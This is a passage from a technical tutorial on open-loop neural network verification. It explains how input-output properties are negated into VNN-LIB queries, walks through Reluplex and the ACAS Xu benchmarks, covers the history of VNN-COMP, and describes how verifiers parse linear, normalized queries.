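# Open-loop neural network verification queries: stating input-output properties in VNN-LIB, and what existing verifiers can check

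## What an open-loop verification query asks

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some region. Ordinary testing checks the network's outputs only on a sample of inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the space of inputs is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on even a large sample can still go wrong elsewhere, for instance on inputs that an attacker has chosen. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about it, and looks for either a proof that the statement holds throughout the region or an input where it fails.

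Open-loop queries are the simplest kind of question to ask a verifier. They concern only the network's numerical inputs and outputs, not what happens as a result, such as a car braking. Researchers exchange these queries in a text format called VNN-LIB, and most verifiers have accepted only a narrow class of them.

### The network as a function

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers in a fixed order. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, layer i computes z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), and the network is the composition f = f_n ∘ … ∘ f_1. Verification starts after training has set the weights and biases, and treats them as constants.

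The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often has no activation function (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*), so outputs can be negative as well as positive.

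A verifier receives the network as a file in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange). The file stores a graph of elementary operators, such as MatMul for matrix multiplication, Add and Relu, with the trained weights as constants. Users train a network f in a machine-learning framework and then export it, so a proof covers the exported network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls the exported network f* to distinguish it from f. The query is in a separate file that does not contain the weights. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) describes this separation as deliberate, because it lets verifiers work directly on the file that people deploy.

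A network small enough to check by hand will serve as an example. It has two inputs, x0 and x1, each between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two outputs:

```
h0 = max(0, x0 − x1)
h1 = max(0, x1 − x0)
h2 = max(0, x0 + x1)

y0 = h0 + h1
y1 = h2
```

All biases are zero. As an ONNX graph, the network is a MatMul, a Relu and a second MatMul. At the input (0.75, 0.25) the hidden values are 0.5, 0 and 1, so the outputs are y0 = 0.5 and y1 = 1. At (0.2, 0.9) the hidden values are 0, 0.7 and 1.1, which gives y0 = 0.7 and y1 = 1.1.

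At most one of h0 and h1 is positive at any input, and their sum, y0, is always |x0 − x1|. The second output, y1, equals x0 + x1 wherever x0 + x1 is not negative, which includes the whole unit square. This formula can fail outside the square. For example, at (−1, 0) the ReLU makes y1 equal to 0 instead of −1. People use verifiers because networks of practical size have no formula that a person could read off like this.

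### From property to query

A property states what the user wants to be true. Its usual form, as Cordeiro and colleagues give it, is

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)),

where P picks out the input region and Q the acceptable outputs. For the example network, P could require both inputs to lie in [0, 1], and Q could require y0 < 1.1. This property holds, since two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart.

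Verifiers do not work on the property in that form. They work on its negation. "For all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))" is false exactly when some x satisfies P(x) and not Q(f(x)), so the verifier searches for such an x. The input condition P survives the negation unchanged and only the output condition Q flips. The example property turns into this query:

0 ≤ x0 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and y0 ≥ 1.1.

Searching for a counterexample makes both possible outcomes easier to handle. If the property fails, a single input proves it, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network once on that input. If the property holds, the query's constraints contradict each other, and computer scientists already had solvers and methods for proving such contradictions. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as whether, given the network, some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true.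 The assignment covers only the inputs because the network determines everything else.

Negation also turns a condition joined by "and" into one joined by "or". Local robustness, for example, is the property that small changes to one particular input leave a classifier's answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues write the region as all x within a distance ε of the given input, and the output condition as y_c > y_j for every class j other than the correct class c. With ten classes, the condition is nine comparisons joined by "and". In the query, the negated comparisons are joined by "or", because a single rival class that scores at least as high as the correct one breaks the property. If distance is measured as the largest change to any one coordinate, the region is a box, with a separate lower and upper bound on each coordinate.

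VNN-LIB 1.0 left this negation to the user, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among the format's weaknesses. Forgetting to negate the property is easy to do and hard to notice. If someone wants to prove y0 < 1.1 and writes y0 < 1.1 into the query, the verifier quickly finds an input that satisfies it, say (0, 0). This result could be misread as a counterexample, but it only shows that the property holds for that one input. Under the rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a specification defines counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that there are none (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

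### What the verdicts mean

A verifier returns "sat", short for satisfiable, when it has found an input that meets every condition in the query, so the property fails. "Unsat" means that no such input exists and the property holds. A verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

The query y0 ≥ 1.1 over the unit square is unsat. With a threshold of 0.9, the query is sat, and (1, 0) is a counterexample because y0 is 1 there.

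A verifier is sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and complete if it produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) define the terms in roughly this way in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

The example network shows how a sound method can be incomplete. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network's outputs, carries a lower and an upper bound through the layers one operation at a time. Over the unit square, x0 − x1 lies in [−1, 1], so h0 lies in [0, 1]. The same reasoning puts h1 in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2] for y0, although its true range is [0, 1], because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that h0 and h1 are never positive together. Both bounds are correct, but 1.1 falls between them, so they don't decide the query and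 the method must return unknown.

Splitting the square into four quarters, by halving each input's range, fixes this. In the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5, neither h0 nor h1 can exceed 0.5, so y0 is at most 1. In the quarter where x0 is at least 0.5 and x1 is at most 0.5, x1 − x0 is never positive, so h1 is zero and y0 is again at most 1. The other two quarters are symmetric to these. Since y0 can't reach 1.1 in any quarter, the verdict is unsat. This strategy of bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound, and Boetius and colleagues cite interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the input region as one complete version. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes the same distinction between families of methods. The literature calls methods that solve a system of constraints "complete verification" and methods that push an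 over-approximated set of inputs through the network "approximate verification".

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide a query in finite time, but that can be longer than anyone will wait. At VNN-COMP every query has a time limit, and a tool that exceeds it scores zero, the same as for answering unknown. A tool gains 10 points for a right verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one, so the scoring strongly favours answering unknown over guessing.

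Authors define soundness and completeness differently. Suppose a verifier answers sat to y0 ≥ 1.1 merely because its upper bound on y0 is 2. Boetius and colleagues would call it unsound, since its counterexample is not genuine. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if the property holds whenever the solver says it does, and they count a false alarm as a failure of completeness. A claim of soundness therefore always rules out false proofs, but whether it also rules out false alarms depends on the paper's definition.

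### Linear and normalized queries

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) defines an open-loop query as a formula of polynomial real arithmetic over the network's input and output variables. The formula consists of atoms, which are single comparisons such as y0 ≥ 1.1. Both sides of a comparison may add and multiply variables. A query can combine atoms with "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement.

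A query is linear if each of its atoms compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in y0 − 2·x1 ≤ 0.3. An atom that multiplies two variables or squares one makes the query nonlinear.

A query is normalized if it has the shape

A_1 and … and A_k and (C_1 or … or C_m),

where every A is an atom over the inputs alone and every C is a conjunction of atoms, that is, atoms joined by "and". The A's fix one input region. Each C describes one way for the network to misbehave inside it. The atoms in the C's may concern outputs only, or they may be mixed constraints, which contain input and output variables together.

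Four queries over the example network show that the two conditions are independent. Each query also includes the bounds 0 ≤ x0 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.

| Query | Linear | Normalized | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 ≥ 1.1 | yes | yes | unsat |
| y0 > x0 and y0 > x1 | yes | yes, with mixed constraints | unsat |
| (x0 ≤ 0.2 or x0 ≥ 0.8) and y0 ≥ 0.9 | yes | no | sat |
| y0 · y0 > y1 | no | yes | unsat |

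The query y0 > x0 and y0 > x1 checks whether the distance between the inputs can exceed both of them. It cannot, because neither input is negative, so the distance is at most the larger input. The property behind this query does not quite fit the form "P(x) implies Q(f(x))", because Q depends only on the outputs and this condition compares outputs with inputs. The definition by Teuber and colleagues still allows it.

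In the query with x0 ≤ 0.2 or x0 ≥ 0.8, each atom is linear, and the problem is the "or" between two input regions. The counterexample (0, 1) gives y0 = 1. The query can be split into two normalized queries, one with x0 ≤ 0.2 and one with x0 ≥ 0.8, and the answer is sat if either is sat. One such "or" adds one query, but ten of them joined by "and" can produce 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, so a query that can be normalized in principle may still take too much computation to normalize in practice.

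The query y0 · y0 > y1 has an acceptable logical form, but it contains a product of two variables, which no rearrangement of "and" and "or" can remove. The query is unsat because y0 is at most 1, so squaring cannot increase it, and y0 is never more than x0 + x1, which is y1. The two sides are equal at the corner (1, 0).

Teuber and colleagues state that off-the-shelf verifiers, such as nnenum and Marabou, support only linear, normalized queries. An earlier survey by Liu and colleagues assumed that the input region is a polytope (the set of points satisfying finitely many linear inequalities) and that the acceptable outputs form either a polytope or the complement of one. Under these assumptions, negating the output condition always gives a query that is linear, normalized and not mixed.

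As a description of the field, the claim combines a limit on arithmetic with a limit on logic, and one may be more accurate than the other. On arithmetic, Cordeiro and colleagues, a year later, say only that the conditions are "most commonly linear". On logic, Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition allowed "or" over groups of conditions on the inputs as well as on the outputs, which is wider than the normalized form and would allow the query with two input regions. But a tool can satisfy that rule by splitting such a query into normalized ones before its main algorithm starts, so the rule alone does not show that the algorithms themselves can handle more than normalized queries. A verifier that accepts linear, normalized queries in general may still not accept mixed constraints, which the definition includes and the older polytope formulation leaves out.

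### Open loop and closed loop

A correct proof about a network's inputs and outputs does not guarantee that the machine it controls is safe. Closed-loop verification, as Kochdumper and colleagues describe it, checks whether a physical system controlled by the network reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states over time. Each output changes the system's state, and the new state supplies the network's next input.

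Adaptive cruise control, the running example of Teuber and colleagues, shows the difference. The network takes the gap to the car in front and the relative speed as inputs, and outputs an acceleration. Suppose a verifier proves that the network commands maximum braking whenever the gap is below 10. With the maximum braking of 100 used in the paper's experiments, a car closing in at a speed of 50 needs a gap of 50²/(2 · 100) = 12.5 to avoid a collision. A car that reaches a gap of 10 at that speed will therefore crash even though the network satisfies the property.

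Teuber and colleagues address this by first working out the right property to check. A separate proof about the car's motion establishes which accelerations are safe in which states, and the open-loop query is then used to check whether the network ever chooses any other acceleration. One controller they trained, with four layers of 64 ReLU neurons, did so on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those choices led to crashes. Further training removed the unsafe choices except at very small gaps, where they suggest a backup controller that brakes. The query includes a squared speed, from the stopping-distance condition, and several layers of "and" and "or", from the list of permitted manoeuvres. Because the query is neither linear nor normalized, they report that no off-the-shelf verifier could take it as it stood.

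## The first queries and the VNN-LIB 1.0 format, 2017 to 2023

In 2017 verifiers had no shared query format, and researchers often wrote queries directly into a tool's source code. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for ten properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Those properties became a standard benchmark, and researchers now write them as short text files in VNN-LIB 1.0.

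### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks that reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that simulation is not enough for a network because it can misbehave at inputs between the simulated ones.

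Seven numbers describe an encounter. Five of them are inputs to a network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The other two numbers determine which network to use. They are the previous advisory and τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible advisories and nine values of τ. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each advisory: clear-of-conflict (COC, meaning no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

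Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, extends the simplex method, which either finds values that satisfy a set of linear constraints or shows that none exist. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, because max(0, z) is not linear. Splitting every ReLU into a case where z is positive and a case where it is not would make the constraints linear, but 300 ReLUs can give 2^300 combinations. Reluplex instead uses one variable for each ReLU's input and another for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input). It corrects these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only after correcting it five times.

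Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes max(0, v) + max(0, −v) from one input v, much as the example network computes y0. The query is whether some v between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5 to meet its lower bound, so the first ReLU must output 0.5 although its input is still 0. Raising that input to 0.5 repairs the ReLU and makes v equal to 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex returns sat without any splitting.

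General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on the real networks. The team posed eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours each. Of the four logic solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. The optimisation software Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties, φ1 to φ10, were harder. The table gives the shape of the output condition after negation, as well as the results.

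| Property | Requirement | Negated output condition | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC score is at most 1500 | one comparison | 45 | holds for 41, 4 timeouts |
| φ2 | Same region: COC score is not the highest | four comparisons joined by "and" | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: COC score is not the lowest | four joined by "and" | 42 | holds for all |
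| φ4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: COC score is not the lowest | four joined by "and" | 42 | holds for all |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right is lowest | four joined by "or" | 1 | holds |
| φ6 | Intruder far away: COC is lowest | four joined by "or" | 1 | holds |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: neither strong turn is lowest | two groups joined by "or" | 1 | timeout |
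| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or COC is lowest | three pairs joined by "or" | 1 | fails |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left is lowest | four joined by "or" | 1 | holds |
| φ10 | Intruder far away, previous advice strong left: COC is lowest | four joined by "or" | 1 | holds |

All ten queries are linear, and all but φ6 have a single box as their input region. In φ6 the angle θ is either at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, so its input region is two boxes. The 41 proofs for φ1 took about four and a half days of computing in total.

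The 35 failures of φ2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The failure of φ8, however, was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and the team planned to retrain that network.

### One property in words, numbers and negation

In words, φ3 requires that a network never advise clear-of-conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues define the region with these bounds:

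```
1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980
v_int ≥ 960
```

A heading difference ψ close to π means the two aircraft are flying in nearly opposite directions. The last three lines have no upper bound, so the networks' input range limits the angle to π and both speeds to 1200.

Let y0 be the score for clear-of-conflict and y1 to y4 the other four scores. The property requires some other advisory to have a lower score:

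y1 < y0 or y2 < y0 or y3 < y0 or y4 < y0.

The query therefore combines the input bounds with the negation of this condition:

y0 ≤ y1 and y0 ≤ y2 and y0 ≤ y3 and y0 ≤ y4.

Here negation turns an "or" into an "and", the reverse of what happens with robustness. Katz and colleagues tested φ3 on 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advice was clear-of-conflict and τ was 60 seconds or more.

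People make mistakes with the scores because this network advises the action with the lowest score, while most classifiers choose the class with the highest. Anyone who applies the usual habit to φ3 would write y0 ≥ y1 and so on, which is satisfied when the network rates clear-of-conflict as the worst option. That would be good behaviour in a head-on encounter, but the verifier would report it as a counterexample. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), written by organisers of the competition, contains a similar confusion. It describes a property under which neither strong turn is the worst option when an intruder is approaching head-on. But its formula requires that neither strong turn have the lowest score, which forbids the network from advising strong turns in that situation.

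The order of the scores matters too. Katz and colleagues' description of the system lists the advisories as clear-of-conflict (COC), weak right, strong right, weak left, strong left. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier, gives the order of the network outputs as COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. COC comes first in both lists, so φ3 is unaffected. For φ5, however, someone who took the first list as the output order would check the score for weak right instead of strong right.

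Units are another source of mistakes. The networks do not take feet and radians directly. Users first subtract a constant from each input and divide by another, which brings the five inputs to a similar scale. The bounds in a query need the same treatment:

| Input | Bounds in φ3 | Subtract | Divide by | Rescaled bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1500 to 1800 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
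| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | 2π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ | 3.10 to π | 0 | 2π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 980 to 1200 | 650 | 1100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 960 to 1200 | 600 | 1200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If someone enters the speed as 980 instead of 0.3, the verifier cannot detect the error and will give a correct verdict about a region far outside the network's training data. The outputs are also on a different scale. This does not affect φ3, which only compares scores with each other, but the threshold of 1500 in φ1 becomes about 3.99.

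Image classifiers have the same problem with the distance ε in a robustness property. In an example from *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), users of a clothing image classifier subtract 0.2860 from each pixel and divide the result by 0.3530. The distance ε must also be divided by 0.3530, but nothing should be subtracted from it, because it is a difference between two pixel values. A change of 0.1 in the original image is therefore a change of about 0.28 in the network's input.

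### From private formats to a shared one

By 2021 there were more than 20 verification algorithms, but still almost as little agreement on formats as in 2017. Shriver and colleagues compared 13 verifiers. Reluplex and Neurify had hard-coded properties, three others shared a format called RLV, and the rest took properties through their own programming interfaces in Python or Julia. Several could read ONNX networks but supported different sets of operators. ERAN supported 22, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each.

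As a result, researchers kept redoing the same work. They converted the ACAS Xu benchmark from Reluplex's format to RLV for two other verifiers, and to ONNX with hard-coded properties for a third. Nobody converted Neurify's DAVE benchmark, and no other verifier used it. Shriver and colleagues wrote a translator, DNNV, with which verifiers could run 74% of existing benchmarks, up from 30%. About 2,000 of its 8,400 lines of code connect it to the 13 verifiers.

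This lack of standards limited the first VNN-COMP, in 2020. Brix and colleagues report that only one of the eight teams took part in every benchmark category. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so the running times were not comparable. VNN-LIB was still under discussion, and VNN-COMP put it on the programme of that July's workshop.

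In 2021 the VNN-COMP organisers decided to run all the tools themselves on rented cloud machines. Every tool therefore had to accept the same files, so they chose ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) defines a problem instance as a network, a specification and a time limit. Twelve teams entered, and at least two of the tools, nnenum and NV.jl, added support for VNN-LIB that year. The ACAS Xu benchmark now had 186 instances, which covered φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, including those Katz and colleagues had skipped, and the other six properties on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds, and nnenum finished one instance of φ2 in 6.4 seconds.

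In 2021 tools did not have to produce a counterexample when they answered sat, so the query format alone could not settle disagreements between tools, and the organisers had to rely on methods such as a majority vote. They introduced a standard counterexample format in 2022, and from then on a tool lost points if it answered sat without a valid counterexample.

Brix and colleagues observe that more and more teams registered for the competition without submitting a tool, and suggest that the effort of supporting the standard formats and the wide variety of benchmarks may have discouraged them. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition still used both formats in 2026.

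### A VNN-LIB 1.0 file, line by line

The following file checks whether y0 ≤ 1.1 on the example network when both inputs are between 0 and 1:

```
; Property: y0 <= 1.1 on the unit square

(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; input x0
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; input x1
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; output y0
(declare-const Y_1 Real)   ; output y1

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
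(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_0 1.1))
```

The first line is a comment, as is anything after a semicolon. It is the only place where the file mentions the property itself.

The next four lines declare the network's inputs, X_0 and X_1, and its outputs, Y_0 and Y_1, as real numbers. The query does not use Y_1, but the file declares it because some tools count the declarations to get the number of inputs and outputs.

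The syntax comes from SMT-LIB, a language for general-purpose logic solvers, and puts the operator before its arguments. For example, `(>= X_0 0.0)` means X_0 ≥ 0. Longer expressions nest, so Y_0 − 2·X_1 ≤ 0.3 becomes `(<= (- Y_0 (* 2.0 X_1)) 0.3)`. VNN-LIB files write negative numbers as `-0.3`, whereas SMT-LIB requires `(- 0.3)`.

Each `assert` adds a condition, and all the conditions must hold together. Four assertions here define the input box. The last one negates the output condition, so the verifier looks for an input in the box at which y0 is at least 1.1. As before, the verdict is unsat.

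No line in this file connects the Y variables to the X variables, so an ordinary SMT-LIB solver would return `sat`, for instance with both inputs at 0 and Y_0 at 5. The connection comes from the ONNX file, which the user gives to the verifier separately. When Katz and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers in 2017, they had to write out the network in the solver's language. Each ReLU needed a line like `(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))`, where `ite` means "if, then, else". With VNN-LIB, the same property file works for all 45 ACAS Xu networks.

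### The ACAS Xu property and local robustness

The ACAS Xu property φ3 needs a longer file but no new syntax:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; distance
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; angle to the intruder
(declare-const X_2 Real)   ; heading of the intruder
(declare-const X_3 Real)   ; own speed
(declare-const X_4 Real)   ; speed of the intruder
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; clear-of-conflict
(declare-const Y_1 Real)   ; weak left
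(declare-const Y_2 Real)   ; weak right
(declare-const Y_3 Real)   ; strong left
(declare-const Y_4 Real)   ; strong right

(assert (>= X_0 -0.303532))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009550))
(assert (<= X_1 0.009550))
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
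(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The bounds that need rounding are rounded outwards here, so the box is slightly larger than the region in the property and an unsat verdict still covers the whole region. Rounding inwards would leave a thin strip of the region unchecked.

Local robustness needs an "or". Take a classifier for handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels as inputs and ten scores as outputs, where the highest score wins. The property is that an image of a 3 remains a 3 when each pixel changes by at most 0.05, one of the distances in a 2021 competition benchmark. Leaving out most of the repetitive lines, the file is:

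```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
; ... and so on up to X_783
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
; ... and so on up to Y_9

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.05))
; ... two bounds for each of the other pixels

(assert (or
  (>= Y_0 Y_3)
  (>= Y_1 Y_3)
  (>= Y_2 Y_3)
  (>= Y_4 Y_3)
  (>= Y_5 Y_3)
  (>= Y_6 Y_3)
  (>= Y_7 Y_3)
  (>= Y_8 Y_3)
  (>= Y_9 Y_3)
))
```

The first pixel is black, with value 0, so it can only get lighter. The full file has 794 declarations and 1,568 bounds.

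The nine comparisons must go inside one `or`. VNN-LIB joins separate assertions with "and", so if someone writes the comparisons as nine assertions, the verifier looks for an image on which all nine rival classes score at least as high as 3. A network could constantly confuse 3 with 8 without ever ranking 3 last, so the verifier would return unsat and the user would wrongly take it as proof of robustness. This mistake is harder to notice than forgetting to negate a property, which often leads to a suspiciously easy sat.

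Some benchmarks avoid the "or" by checking an easier property. Bak and colleagues describe one on small colour images that checks only one wrong class per image, the class whose number follows that of the correct class. Its negated output condition is a single comparison, but an unsat verdict rules out only misclassification as that class.

The comparisons are reversed for ACAS Xu, because robustness there means that the same advisory keeps the lowest score. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs of one network at five distances. For one input, they found a counterexample at 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025.

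### Strict and non-strict comparisons

Strictly speaking, the last line of the file for y0 ≤ 1.1 is wrong, because the negation of y0 ≤ 1.1 is y0 > 1.1 and the file has `>=`. This doesn't change the result, because y0 never exceeds 1.

With the property y0 ≤ 1 it does matter. The property holds on the unit square, but with

```
(assert (>= Y_0 1.0))
```

as the last line, the verdict is sat, and the verifier returns an input such as (1, 0). Running the network on this input doesn't expose the mistake: y0 is exactly 1, so the input satisfies the query. The correct line is `(assert (> Y_0 1.0))`, and with it the verdict is unsat.

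Writing ≥ where the correct negation is > adds only the boundary to the search, so an unsat verdict still proves the property, though a sat verdict may be a false alarm. Writing > where the correct negation is ≥ is worse, because it leaves the boundary out of the search and can hide a counterexample. For example, the property y0 < 1 fails at (1, 0), but if someone negates it as y0 > 1, the verdict is unsat and the user believes a false property.

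The φ3 and robustness files don't have this problem. Robustness requires a strictly higher score for the correct class, so its exact negation uses non-strict inequalities and a tie counts as a failure. Similarly, if clear-of-conflict ties for the lowest score, the φ3 query counts it as lowest.

Users cannot always write the strict version, because many tools support only non-strict constraints. Katz and colleagues omitted strict inequalities from their description of simplex for simplicity, but noted that extensions can handle them. A common workaround is to add a small margin to the threshold. If `(>= Y_0 1.001)` is unsat, then y0 < 1.001 everywhere in the region, which is slightly weaker than the intended property. A margin is especially useful when the network often outputs exactly the threshold. For example, if an output passes through a final ReLU and should always be 0, every input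 satisfies `(>= Y_0 0.0)`, so the query needs a strict comparison or a margin to be useful.

### What the 2023 paper fixed and what it left open

The competition had been using a preliminary version of VNN-LIB for two years when the standard's developers described it in a workshop paper, *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023). The standard uses an ONNX file for the network and a file in SMT-LIB syntax for the property. It then supported 21 ONNX operators, enough for nearly all the competition's sequential networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. It did not yet cover residual networks, whose connections skip layers, although the competition had used them since 2021.

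The paper also requires each variable's name to match the name of the input or output in the ONNX file, followed by an index. For an input with several dimensions, such as an image, users can write one index per dimension, as in X_0-1, or number all the entries in a single sequence. Demarchi and colleagues recommend the first notation as clearer. For the second, they specify row-major order, which numbers the first row, then the second, but their formula gives column-major order. In a matrix with two rows and three columns, the second entry of the first row has index 1 in row-major order, but the formula gives 2. If one tool followed the text and another followed the formula, they would apply the same bounds to different pixels.

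Whether a file should contain the property or its negation is also unclear from the paper. Its example is a cruise-control network whose acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. (The accompanying text gives the range as −1 to 3.) The example lists the desired range next to the input bounds, and the paper describes output constraints as safe zones. But under the competition's rules, which Bak and colleagues had set out two years earlier, a file describes a counterexample, so the output condition has to be the negation of the desired range:

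```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

Other documentation has the same problem. *TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about a tool that converts VNN-LIB files to a faster binary format, explains `(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))` as a condition that every input must meet. NNV's tutorial describes the output constraints in a file as the safety property. Users can't tell from the syntax which interpretation is right, so they have to know the competition's rule.

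The paper does not define a grammar for queries or specify how much of SMT-LIB a verifier must accept. In practice, this depended on the parser, the part of a tool that reads the file. Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, wrote an example parser that many teams could use. *vnnlib*, a later package by David Shriver, accepts more of SMT-LIB but can produce output in the same form, so teams can swap one parser for the other. VNN-COMP refers entrants to *vnnlib*.

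The common parser turns each file into a list. Every entry pairs an input box with one or more output conditions, and each output condition is a set of linear inequalities that must hold together. A single linear inequality describes a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. For the query y0 ≥ 1.1 on the example network, the result is:

```
box:     [[0, 1], [0, 1]]
outputs: [ ([[-1, 0]], [-1.1]) ]
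```

The box gives a lower and an upper bound for each input. The second line means −1·y0 + 0·y1 ≤ −1.1, or equivalently y0 ≥ 1.1. The parser writes every inequality with ≤, so this form cannot record that a comparison was strict.

The ACAS Xu query φ3 becomes one box with a single output condition of four inequalities, since all four must hold together. The robustness query has one box with nine output conditions of one inequality each, and satisfying any of them is enough for a counterexample. The two ranges of θ in φ6 give two boxes. Lists can be much longer, as in a database-index benchmark described by Bak and colleagues, where a network predicts an entry's position from its key. Each range of keys has its own range of acceptable positions, so every box needs its own output conditions.

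Most competition files fit this structure. According to *TorchVNNLIB*, about 58% of the properties in the 2024 competition consist only of input bounds and output constraints joined by "and", and another 24% add an "or" over the outputs. Five simple patterns cover about 97%. NNV reads VNN-LIB files into much the same form, with lower and upper bounds for the inputs and half-spaces for the outputs. Reading the files can still be slow. *TorchVNNLIB* reports that a typical file takes about 152 milliseconds to read, compared with 1.4 milliseconds for its binary version. VNN-LIB 2.0 came with shared parsers, which its release announcement reports were 2 to 1,000 times faster than those of some existing verifiers.

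Some linear queries do not fit the list. VNN-LIB 1.0 can easily express the query y0 > x0 and y0 > x1 from the example network, because its syntax allows inputs and outputs in the same comparison. But the common parser's boxes contain only inputs and its half-spaces only outputs, so neither can represent a comparison such as y0 > x0.

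## Why verifiers take linear, normalized queries

The common parser turns every file into boxes and half-spaces because most verifiers compute with those shapes. Finding the largest value of a linear expression over a box takes one multiplication per input, and a half-space constraint on the outputs adds one row to the network's last matrix. Most other queries need extra work, such as solving an optimisation problem or splitting the query into cases.

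The amount of extra work depends on the kind of verifier. α,β-CROWN propagates bounds, while CORA, PyRAT, nnenum and NNV propagate sets, and Marabou and NeuralSAT solve systems of constraints. These categories overlap; for example, Marabou also propagates bounds, and α,β-CROWN uses an integer-programming solver for some small networks.

### Bound propagation over a box

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the tool's developers, defines the verifier's task as proving F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. F can be any function built from operations the tool supports. For the query y0 ≥ 1.1 on the example network, F is 1.1 − y0.

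Interval arithmetic gave y0 a range of [0, 2] and could not decide this query. α,β-CROWN keeps track of how h0 and h1 depend on the inputs by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

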